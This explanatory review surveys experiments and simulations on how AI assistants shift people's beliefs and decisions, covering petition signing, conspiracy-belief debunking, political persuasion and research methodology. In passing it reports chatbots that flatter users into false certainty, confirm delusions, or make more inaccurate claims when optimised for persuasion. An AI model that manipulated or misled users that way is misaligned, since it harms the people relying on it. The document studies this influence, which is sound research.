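# Experiments and simulations on how AI assistants change what people believe and decide

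## What these studies measure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions, give advice and draft text in conversation. They run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Psychologists, political scientists and AI researchers study whether talking to an assistant changes what a person thinks or does, by how much, and for how long. Some studies test deliberate influence, for example by telling a chatbot to argue for a policy and checking whether people come to support it. Others examine unintended influence, such as when a user believes a wrong answer to a medical question.

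Some of these studies are human experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to different conversations and compare the groups afterwards. The others are simulations, in which a computer plays out the conversation with an artificial user. In both, researchers must first decide what counts as a change in belief or decision.

### Beliefs, attitudes, confidence and decisions

A belief is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, such as the claim that a vaccine is safe. An attitude is how far a person supports or opposes something, such as a policy or a politician. A decision is a choice a person actually makes, such as a purchase, donation, signature or vote.

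*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, makes a similar distinction using the example of a person deciding whether to back a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might change the person's beliefs by convincing them that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. It might instead press the person into the view that economic need outranks protecting nature, without misleading them about the site. The paper calls this view a value judgment, which comes close to an attitude. Or the person's beliefs and values might stay the same, but they might submit a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that misstates their position. A questionnaire about whether the site is scrubland would detect only the change in belief.

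Confidence is how sure someone is of their answer, and it can change even when the answer doesn't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the two separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence on a slider from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for one of the options, and answered again. Answers alone would not show that someone's confidence had dropped from 90 to 60, or that someone who switched answers had barely been sure of the first one.

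The two measures can also lead to different conclusions about the same conversations. In the first experiment, some students had a chatbot that was right in all four of their earlier conversations, and others had one that was right in half of them. In the final conversation, the first group's confidence moved an estimated 14 points further towards the chatbot's position. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, was 0.026. The number of students won over differed in the same direction, but the p-value was 0.086, above the customary threshold of 0.05.

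The difference between attitudes and decisions probably matters, because most of the field has measured attitudes while most of the worry is about what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, and also raised stated support for the petitions.

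The experiments showed no sign that versions of the chatbot that changed more minds also collected more signatures. The correlation between the two effects (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 across the fifteen versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. A prompt that told the chatbot to pack its replies with information did best on attitudes and worst on signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for the best strategy).

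Fifteen conditions and eight strategies are few data points for estimating a correlation. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.05 across fifteen conditions is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5, so there could still be a moderate link. The eight strategies also differed by no more than 7.5 points on signing, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. But the same fifteen conditions did show a correlation of 0.87 between how much participants said they had learned and how far their support moved. A link that strong between support and signatures would probably have shown up too.

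An exploratory analysis suggests this may be because the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who did. If this holds up, measuring only support is a poor way to predict signatures, because the people whose attitudes change are mostly not the people who sign.

### Why researchers assign people at random

The obvious way to look for influence is to study real conversations, which are plentiful. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they found that about one in 1,300 (0.076%) had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, for example because the assistant confirmed a delusion. An experiment with a few thousand participants would produce only two or three such conversations, so logs are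 better suited to finding rare events.

How the conversations affected users is a different question. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues say they cannot attribute the rise to any single cause.

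More chat logs would not help much, because a log does not record what the user would have believed without the conversation. A man who tells a chatbot about a conspiracy and leaves convinced of it may have mostly believed it before he started.

Random assignment provides the missing comparison. Chance decides who talks to which chatbot, so with enough people the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and all other traits, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the group averages comes from the treatment or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. The treatment effect is this difference in average outcome between people assigned to a treatment and people assigned to a control.

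Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a new tram line from 0 to 100. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that argues for the tram, and half talk to a chatbot about cooking (researchers call this an active control). Both groups start at an average of 50. Afterwards the treated group stands at 58 and the control group at 51, so the effect is

(58 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 7 points.

The treated group rose by 8. The control group, which heard nothing about trams, rose by 1, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people reconsider. The treated group would presumably have risen by 1 without the treatment too.

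The 7-point effect is an average. Everyone might have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten might have moved by 70 and the rest not at all, which would raise very different concerns. It is also the effect of being assigned to the conversation, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. If only half of the treated group talked to the chatbot, and assignment did nothing to the others, the effect on those who did talk was about 14 points. Effects on yes/no outcomes are calculated the same way but measured in percentage points, so the 12.8-point effect on petition signing means about 13 extra signers for every 100 people assigned to the persuasive chatbot.

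### What experiments and simulations can each answer

A human experiment tests whether a conversation with a particular model changed a particular outcome in the people who took part. These experiments are slow and cost money, and ethics rules forbid some of the most interesting ones, such as assigning users to spend three months with a chatbot that feeds their delusions.

Researchers use two kinds of simulation to study cases that experiments cannot. In the first, a mathematical model, they write down the rule by which a user updates beliefs and compute what follows. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* for a perfectly rational user and a chatbot that agrees with the user some of the time regardless of the facts. The more often the chatbot did this, the more simulated users ended up at least 99%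 sure of something false. Such a model can show that a mechanism is possible and which part of the model drives it, but not how many real users would be affected, since real users may not follow the rule. In the second kind, researchers prompt language models to answer as human participants would. This is an inexpensive way to forecast how an experiment might come out, but how far to trust the forecasts depends on how well earlier ones matched human data.

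### From credible speakers to live chatbots

Researchers ran experiments on persuasion long before computers could attempt it. The psychologist Carl Hovland studied what changes people's opinions, first for the US War Department during the Second World War and then at Yale, where his group varied who delivered a message, what it contained and who received it. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) examined the speaker's role, and the Yale group came to describe credibility as a mix of expertise and trustworthiness. Other researchers studied how people take advice. In the judge-advisor experiment, which dates from the 1990s, a participant estimates something like the distance between two cities, sees an advisor's estimate and may then revise their own. The size of the revision shows how much the advice influenced them. *A Systematic Review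 of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two distinct streams, laboratory experiments and observational research inside organisations. Research on chatbots has since split in much the same way, into experiments and observational studies of chat logs.

Researchers first studied computers as advisors that gave a number, a yes/no cue or a fixed explanation, and found that people trusted them too little in some settings and too much in others. Language models then made it practical to test persuasion in free text. Participants in early studies read a paragraph written by a model, while newer studies let them argue back. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved political attitudes 41% more than a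 200-word message by the same model, and that the advantage was 52% for the later GPT-4.5. By 2026 researchers were comparing chatbots with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pools 16,088 conversations on political attitudes and finds that the AI systems were more persuasive than every class of human persuader tested, including political canvassers. Jones and colleagues point out that these persuasion studies mostly lack the earlier research's interest in the source. Participants typically talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas ordinary users return to the same assistant for months and form a view of it. Jones and colleagues return to the judge-advisor idea in their own experiments to fill this gap.

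### Four kinds of validity, and a fifth principle

A result can go wrong in several unrelated ways, which methodologists sort into kinds of validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) applies the standard scheme to trials that give people access to AI. It takes four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell, adds a principle of transparency, and derives 33 guidelines from the five. The guidelines are meant for studies of human performance, such as whether programmers write better code with an assistant, but the scheme also works well enough for studies of persuasion. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

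Internal validity concerns whether the treatment caused the difference. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a study, but later events can weaken the comparison. Participants in the control group may use ChatGPT at home, or the company may update the model halfway through. More people may also drop out of one group than the other. If the tram chatbot annoys opponents of the tram so much that they close the window, the remaining participants will look more persuaded than the full group would have.

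Construct validity concerns whether a measure captures what researchers say it captures. In the petition experiments, a careful trial that measured support and drew conclusions about signing would have given what the guidelines call "a credible answer to the wrong question". Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and give a higher rating to match. Construct validity is arguably harder to establish in persuasion studies than in the trials the guidelines were written for, because researchers can test whether code runs but cannot independently confirm a participant's rating of 58 for a tram line.

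Statistical validity concerns whether the data support an effect of the claimed size. A team that tests twelve outcomes in each of four subgroups has run 48 tests, and at the usual 0.05 threshold it should expect two or three "findings" from chance alone. The guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, and a somewhat looser one for direct replications and for very large samples with a preregistered plan. By that standard, the 14-point shift in confidence (p = 0.026) is only suggestive, while the effects on petition signing (p < 0.001) pass.

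External validity is whether a result holds for other people, settings, systems, outcomes and times. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants to have a conversation of about seven minutes, and they doubt that anyone could easily get that much attention outside a paid survey. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later, so measuring only on the first day would have given an effect more than twice as large as the one that lasted. Models also change so quickly that a trial's results may apply to an assistant few people still use.

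The added principle, transparency, concerns whether outsiders can see the prompts, the model version and the data, and whether they get the same finding when they repeat the work. The guidelines cite evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size. This is a reason to discount any striking result in this field until another team has found it too.

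They also offer a practical test for overclaiming, which is to state the population, treatment, comparison, outcome, effect size and period in one sentence. For the second petition experiment, that sentence would be roughly: "Among British adults paid to take a survey, being assigned to a short conversation with a chatbot that sought their signature raised petition signing, measured immediately afterwards, by 19.7 percentage points compared with being assigned to a chat on a neutral topic." The claim "AI can make people act" fails the test because it leaves out the comparison, the effect size and the period.

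## Choosing the treatments and control groups

A treatment effect is a difference in outcomes between a treatment and whatever it is compared with, so its meaning depends on the comparison. Researchers choose the comparison when they turn their question into arms, the groups to which participants may be randomly assigned. To test whether the tram chatbot changes minds at all, they need only two arms, one that talks to it and one that doesn't. To test whether it beats a leaflet or a canvasser, they need an arm that reads the leaflet or talks to a canvasser. To test whether it works through its passenger statistics or its friendly manner, they need versions that lack one or the other. Ideally, two arms differ only in the respect that the question is about, because any other difference could also explain the result.

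### What each control group rules out

The simplest control group has no conversation. Its members rate their support for the tram, do something else for a while and rate it again. Tram news, second thoughts and anything else that would change the ratings without a conversation should affect this group too. So should regression to the mean, the tendency of people who scored unusually high once to score lower the next time. Regression matters most when a study admits only people above some threshold. If researchers recruit conspiracy believers by taking everyone who rates a theory at 50 or more out of 100, some will qualify because they overstated their belief that day, and the group's average will probably fall even without a conversation.

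If the control group has no conversation, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's argument from the effect of chatting. Ten minutes of typing to a polite chatbot might leave people bored, flattered or better disposed towards AI, and any of these could affect how they rate their belief afterwards. An active control group has a conversation too, but without the argument. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) assigned some conspiracy believers to talk with a model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs make better companions. The topic was drawn at random so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 1.5 points in this group, against 14.6 points among people whose chatbot argued against the theory. Regression to the mean and the experience of chatting therefore explain little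 of the effect, unless the two cancelled each other out.

An active control can't separate those two influences, so a study needs both kinds of control if the difference matters. The control topic also has to be unrelated to every participant's belief. A participant who believes that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer could easily bring it up in a chat about the American medical system, and Costello and colleagues told the model in the control arm to avoid conspiracy theories, politics and religion.

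A control group that reads a static message shows how much text persuades without conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, static messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved attitudes by 6.1 and 6.9 points on a 0–100 scale, and conversations with the same models moved them by 2.9 and 3.6 points more. (By these figures, conversation with GPT-4o had a 48% larger effect than its static message, not 41% as the paper reports.) The static messages thus had about two thirds of the conversations' effect.

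Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation with a single message that the model wrote for each participant. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). The other paper's estimate of two thirds is well inside that interval, so the two results are largely consistent, even though the papers' conclusions sound opposed. One concludes that conversation is substantially more persuasive than a message, and the other that a large effect doesn't require dialogue.

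Neither comparison isolates the effect of the back-and-forth. A nine-minute conversation contains more text than a 200-word message and takes longer to get through. A closer match would be to have people read the transcript of someone else's conversation. They would see the same words without taking part in the exchange, although the words would fit them less well.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

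Costello and colleagues set out to examine the parts of their own earlier experiment. In 2024, they had reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a language model made people doubt conspiracy theories they believed. Participants described a theory in their own words and gave their evidence for it. A model summarized this in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then talked with a chatbot prompted to change their minds, and rated the sentence again. A control group talked about something unrelated.

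Costello and colleagues reanalysed the two 2024 experiments and estimated effects of 17.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 19.6) and 12.8 points (10.9 to 14.8) for people with average trust in AI. The effect had not changed substantially two months later. Corrections of conspiracy theories usually have much smaller effects, particularly on committed believers, and many psychologists had concluded that counterevidence barely affects what such people believe.

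The chatbot's evidence may have lowered participants' ratings, but so may deference to an AI that the researchers had introduced as neutral, or a patient and friendly conversation, whatever it contained. The measurement may also have been flawed. Participants wrote out their evidence before the first rating, which might have shifted that rating. The sentence they rated often contained this evidence, so a lower score could mean only that they had given up a detail.

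To choose between these, the researchers used an ablation, a machine-learning term for removing one part of a system to see whether it still works. Study 1 had a baseline arm, which closely followed the 2024 conversation, and seven variants that each changed one thing. Its 1,290 American participants had all named a conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or above, with an average of 82. The chatbot was GPT-4, and the conversation lasted three rounds. Study 2, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, compared the baseline with the single message and the active control.

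The 95% intervals in the table are the ranges of true values that are plausible given the data. A positive difference means belief fell further than in the baseline arm of the same study. The average falls for Study 2 are adjusted for starting belief.

| Arm | People | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) | Difference from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: baseline | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | – |
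| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Chatbot told to keep replies short | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participants told the AI would try to persuade them | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Participant's evidence left out of the rated sentence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
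| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Chatbot forbidden to use evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Study 2: baseline | 336 | 14.6 (12.5 to 16.7) | – |
| One tailored message, no dialogue | 364 | 11.8 (9.7 to 13.8) | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Active control | 203 | 1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

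In Study 1, only the arm without facts did clearly worse. Its prompt still told the chatbot to persuade people and to make clear that it thought the theory was false, but barred it from using evidence, counterarguments or any reasoning. Of the people in this arm who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline arm.

For each of the other six variants, the comparison could reliably detect only a loss of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the baseline effect. The estimated probability that a variant kept at least half the effect is 97% or higher for all six. For the variant that disclosed the AI's aim, however, the probability that it kept at least three quarters of the effect is only 68%. The study is therefore good evidence that a large effect doesn't depend on hiding the AI's purpose. But it can't rule out that disclosure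 removes a third of the effect, which would matter to anyone writing a disclosure rule.

Study 1 also had no control group. It tested which parts of the treatment mattered, so the full treatment was the natural comparison. The researchers put the most people into this baseline arm because every contrast depends on it. However, every fall in Study 1 includes any change that would have happened anyway. If that change was 1.5 points, as in Study 2's active control, the real effect was about 2.3 points in the arm without facts and 9.4 in the baseline arm. The arm without facts would then have kept a quarter of the full effect, rather than the third calculated from the raw numbers.

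A prompt also rarely removes only one thing. Without evidence to offer, the model used analogies, stories and sympathy instead. A language model that coded the chatbot's opening messages found appeals to empathy in 91% of them, compared with 54% in the baseline arm. The experiment therefore compares evidence with stories, and if believers find stories about the victims of 9/11 off-putting, some of the 7-point loss comes from that. There is little sign of this in the transcripts, since messages that relied more on stories or empathy were about as persuasive as others once the analysis controlled for the other strategies. But this is a correlation, because nobody randomised the amount of empathy.

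The prompt for short replies had a similar side effect. It roughly halved the chatbot's side of the conversation, from 1,226 words to 588, but cut the number of factual claims by only a third. Most of the lost text was rapport. This treatment is therefore a fair test of whether long replies are necessary, but because most of the factual claims remained, it is a weak test of whether the chatbot needs to give many facts.

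Arms aren't directly comparable across the two studies. The baseline effect was 10.9 points in Study 1 and 14.6 in Study 2, but Study 2 used a newer model, balanced its sample by party, and defined conspiracy beliefs more broadly. Any of these changes could account for the difference.

Some possible causes of the effect, such as a participant's trust in AI, can't be removed by changing the prompt. The researchers instead asked participants about their trust beforehand and checked whether the effect varied with their answers. Study 2 and the 2024 experiments together included 2,594 people. The effect was 10.7 points (8.3 to 13.1) among people one standard deviation below average trust and 17.4 (15.1 to 19.7) among those one standard deviation above. So deference may well contribute to the effect, though people who trust AI presumably differ from those who don't in other ways too.

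### Randomising many components at once

Ablation needs a separate arm for every variant, so the experiment gets larger as the list of ingredients grows. It also doesn't show how the ingredients combine. A factorial design deals with both problems by randomising each ingredient separately.

Suppose researchers have 1,600 participants and want to test eight prompts, and also whether it helps to tell the chatbot about the person it is talking to. Changing one thing at a time takes nine arms (a baseline, seven other prompts and a personalised version) of about 178 people each. In a factorial design, each participant gets one of the eight prompts at random, and a separate coin flip decides whether the chatbot has the personal information. Half the sample, 800 people, then has a personalised conversation and the other half does not. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone would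 typically shift a difference between two groups, is

SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where SD is the standard deviation of the ratings and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 2.1 points when 178 people face 178, and 1.0 when 800 face 800. The same 1,600 people also provide a comparison of the prompts, with 200 in each. In exchange, the result is a main effect, an average over all the other components in the mix, and it can mislead if personalisation helps with one prompt and hurts with another.

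*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* describes the largest experiments of this kind, which ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. The researchers varied the model (19 in all), its training, the prompt and the use of personal information. The conversations covered 707 political positions, balanced between left and right, so that the results would not depend on how persuadable people are about one policy. One of the eight prompts asked the chatbot only to be as persuasive as possible, and another told it to supply facts and evidence. The other six called for storytelling, appeals to what other people think, appeals to the listener's own moral values, drawing out the listener's views before arguing ("deep canvassing"), techniques from parliamentary debates, or a free choice among all of these.

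The prompt that asked for facts was again the most persuasive. It moved attitudes by 10.6 points, 2.3 more than the plain instruction to persuade (95% interval 1.8 to 2.8). Prompts to use moral values or deep canvassing moved attitudes less than the plain instruction. Personalisation, the source of much of the public worry, added 0.4 points (0.2 to 0.6). Most experiments would miss an effect that small, but the factorial design made this estimate precise enough to detect it.

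The models themselves differed more. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training came with 1.6 extra points (1.1 to 2.1). The researchers also trained two open models, both versions of Meta's Llama, to persuade by using about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but this made no detectable difference (0.3 points). A reward model worked better. This is a second model, trained here on 56,283 conversations, that predicts how far a reply will change someone's attitude and picks the most promising of a dozen or more candidate replies at every turn. It added 2.3 points to the effect of the Llama models but only 0.6 to that of commercial models. The widest gap was between two releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 release was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one.

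Some of these comparisons are less experimental than others, because the researchers could randomly assign people to models but not sizes to models. They came close by giving open models of different sizes the same conversational training, and among these models size clearly mattered. Among models that companies had trained in their own undisclosed ways, the estimate per tenfold increase was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Similarly, the gap between the two GPT-4o releases shows that something OpenAI changed made the model more persuasive, but outsiders can't tell what.

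#### Claims, accuracy and persuasion

Prompts that tell a chatbot to supply facts may persuade well because they produce more checkable claims. The researchers had GPT-4o count these claims in over 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims also changed attitudes more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but the interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99), so the true correlation could be very weak or almost perfect. The researchers also randomised prompts rather than claims, so something else about the prompts could explain the difference. For example, a chatbot told to supply facts may also sound more expert or write more.

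The short-reply arm of Costello and colleagues allows a rough check. That prompt removed 8.5 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each should have made belief fall by about 2.6 points less than in the baseline. Instead, belief fell 2.7 points more, and the interval (−1.5 to 6.9) excludes a reduction of 2.6 points in the effect. The two settings differ in many ways, including that one concerns conspiracy theories and the other policies. Adding another claim to a conversation that already has 26 may also have little effect. Still, the result fits the suggestion by Costello and colleagues that the relevance of evidence matters more than the amount, in which case the number of claims is only a proxy for relevant evidence.

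Making more claims also led to more inaccurate ones. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate across all the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but the prompt for facts lowered the share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 GPT-4o. That release's accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training them on persuasive conversations, which hadn't made them more persuasive, raised it by 4.9 points.

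This doesn't mean that the false claims caused the persuasion. In one arm, the largest Llama model was told to make things up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model with the ordinary prompt for facts (−0.7 points, p = 0.157). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the arm was a weak test of how persuasive deliberate lying could be. A comparison of all the conditions gives better evidence, because among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more false claims weren't more persuasive. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of making many claims quickly.

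A factorial design also allows researchers to estimate the effect of combinations. One study used a machine-learning model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. Each prediction was based on data that excluded the conversation in question, so that none would be selected because of its own chance result. These conversations moved attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, compared with the usual 5.6, and the fact-checker rated 30% of their claims inaccurate, compared with the usual 16%.

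It is less clear how long such effects last. The month-later figure of 36% to 42% comes from people who talked to GPT-4o in the first of the three experiments. The reward model was first used in the second, so nobody knows whether its added effect fades faster or slower than the rest. In the conspiracy experiment, the effect persisted for two months, and this difference is so far unexplained. Perhaps people keep hearing arguments about tax or immigration, while few hear much more about the moon landing.

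#### Why the unit of counting matters

The study's abstract gives a sample of 76,977, which is the total number of responses across its three experiments. The published version adds that these came from 42,357 different accounts on the recruitment platform, so each person gave about 1.8 responses on average.

Repeat participation has less effect on a comparison between prompts, because people who came back were assigned to a prompt again. It would matter a great deal in a study that kept people in the same arm. If 100 people each answer three times about the same chatbot, the researchers have 300 responses but only 100 people's reactions, and treating the responses as if they came from 300 people makes the result look more certain than it is.

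Even with fresh assignment, returning participants could be a problem because they have already argued with a persuasive chatbot and may have learned to resist it or enjoy it. Costello and colleagues found that 75 responses in their Study 1 were second attempts by people they had excluded the first time, most of whom had already talked with the AI. Leaving these responses out changed no comparison by more than 0.8 points. Such a check doesn't justify counting repeat responses in a claim like "we tested 77,000 people", which should give the number of distinct people.

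### Running the conversations as designed

Each treatment or control arm is specified by a prompt and a model name, but participants' experience also depends on the software, the settings and whether the model follows its instructions.

The two GPT-4o releases had the same name but differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain from the best prompt. Researchers therefore need to use one dated version of a model for the whole study and report it, as Costello and colleagues did with gpt-4-0125-preview and gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The exact prompts matter for the same reason. Costello and colleagues changed two sentences of the prompt without facts between two waves of recruitment, then disclosed this and compared how the chatbot behaved under each version. Running all arms at the same time is also wise, because any change a company makes will then reach every arm.

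A software fault can affect some arms more than others. For about the first 20 hours of Study 1, the program that checked whether a participant had described a conspiracy theory failed in only two arms. Those arms measured belief differently from the rest, so they presumably ran on separate code. The researchers classified most of the affected records later but had to exclude 47. In Study 2, eight of the 26 people who dropped out had never received a message from the AI, because the connection to the model failed. Five were in the baseline arm, three in the control and none in the single-message arm. These numbers are small, but a larger fault of this kind would create the differences between arms that random assignment is meant to prevent.

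One safeguard is to limit which parts of the server have access to a participant's treatment arm. The part that fetches the prompt needs this information, and the model necessarily receives the instructions for that arm. Everything else, such as time limits, retries after an error and the display of messages, can use a code number that doesn't reveal the treatment. The people who decide which transcripts are unusable shouldn't know the arm either.

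It also helps to assign people to arms as late as possible. In Study 2, participants named their theory and rated it before they were randomly assigned, so the arm couldn't influence which theory they named or how they rated it. Study 1 had to assign participants earlier because two of its arms changed those steps.

Researchers also have to decide how many turns the conversation lasts. Costello and colleagues gave everyone three rounds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* let participants stop after two turns or continue to ten, and they averaged seven turns and nine minutes even though they earned nothing by staying. A fixed length gives everyone a similar amount of exposure, while letting participants choose is closer to ordinary use and shows how long people are willing to stay. But when participants choose, comparing those who took ten turns with those who took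 two doesn't isolate the effect of length, because those who stay are probably more interested or already being persuaded. To measure that effect, a study has to randomise length.

A model may also refuse to argue for a position. Refusals are likely to cluster on the most sensitive topics and the most aggressive prompts, so deleting those conversations would leave the affected arm with easier topics than the other arms. It is safer to keep all participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to and report how often the model refused in each arm. The estimate is then the effect of using that model with that prompt, including refusals. If a model refuses often in a pilot, researchers can change the model or reword the prompt before the study starts.

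### Checking what the chatbot did

Researchers can use transcripts to check whether an arm delivered its treatment, which matters most when the result is null. If Costello and colleagues had found that the chatbot meant to argue without facts was as persuasive as the baseline, the reason might have been that it still used facts. They could have ruled this out, because that chatbot averaged 0.7 specific empirical claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other arms. Its opening messages cited a credible source 2% of the time, compared with 80% in the baseline arm.

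They also checked the arms whose chatbots should have been identical. The debate arm, for example, used the baseline prompt and changed only what participants read beforehand. In their opening messages, the chatbots in all five arms that shared this prompt used much the same mix of strategies. So, at least at the start of the conversation, the different introductions tested how people responded to a framing rather than to an accidental change in the chatbot's replies.

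Few teams can read tens of thousands of transcripts, so they have language models code them and usually check the codes by having people code a sample too. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, two professional fact-checkers reviewed 198 messages. Their counts of claims correlated at 0.87 with GPT-4o's, and their accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the automated fact-checker's. In the conspiracy research, the model that identified genuine conspiracy beliefs scored 0.80 against human judges on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect.

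A high correlation shows that the program and the people rank messages in a similar order, but their scores can still differ. A program that scored every claim 15 points too low would correlate perfectly with a fact-checker who scored every claim correctly. The researchers also chose the 198 messages to cover the full range of claim counts and accuracy evenly, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would.

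Most importantly, all the messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's most worrying accuracy figures are for later models, whose errors may be subtler and harder for an automated checker to judge. It would be better to sample messages from every model and arm that the conclusions rely on, and to report the average difference between the checker's ratings and people's ratings alongside the correlation.

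## Testing influence that nobody instructed

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told the chatbot to argue for something. People rarely use assistants that way. They ask what happened in a strike, whether they were right to shout at a flatmate, or how to finish a paragraph. The assistant may still change their views by leaving out some facts, agreeing too readily or sounding very confident.

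Uninstructed influence is harder to test because there is no intended direction of change. Researchers can check whether support for a tram line rises after a chatbot is told to argue for it. But if the chatbot only answers questions about the tram, they have to decide which shift would count as influence and what to compare it with.

### What the baseline decides

Suppose average support for the tram is 50 out of 100 among people who have read nothing about it, 54 among those who read a Wikipedia article about it, 55 among those who ask an assistant instructed to give both sides, and 57 among those who ask the same assistant without that instruction. The assistant's influence is then 7, 3 or 2 points, depending on the baseline. The 7 points include whatever people would learn from any decent source. The 3 points are the effect of using the assistant instead of Wikipedia, which is probably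 what a regulator wants to know. The 2 points are the effect of the assistant's default behaviour compared with a balanced answer from the same model.

None of these baselines is guaranteed to be neutral. If the Wikipedia article is biased against the tram, an even-handed assistant will appear to favour the tram.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 American participants read summaries of two events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments. They randomly assigned participants to read either Wikipedia summaries, which served as the baseline, or GPT-4o summaries written in the model's default way, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then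 gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57. The 0.10 difference is equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale. The average was 3.67 with the liberal framing and 3.36 with the conservative framing.

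Every group read a text, so the experiment can't show which text moved people. The default summaries may have made readers more liberal, or Wikipedia may have made them more conservative. AI summaries also differ from Wikipedia in more than slant. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), the same team found that people who read AI summaries of historical events did better on a knowledge test than people who read Wikipedia articles. So some of the shift in opinion could come from readers learning more about the strike. Comparing the liberal and conservative versions avoids this problem because GPT-4o wrote both, and their readers' opinions ended up 0.31 apart.

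The evidence for the default effect is also fairly weak. The effect is 0.14 standard deviations, which would give a p-value of about 0.03 if the four groups were equal in size. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect in each. Smaller samples could explain the lack of significance, but the Bayesian result is harder to reconcile with a real average effect. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, the senior author, Daniel Karell, told PsyPost that he had half expected to find nothing. He thinks the effect appeared because few people knew the events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had none.

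### Two results that seem to disagree

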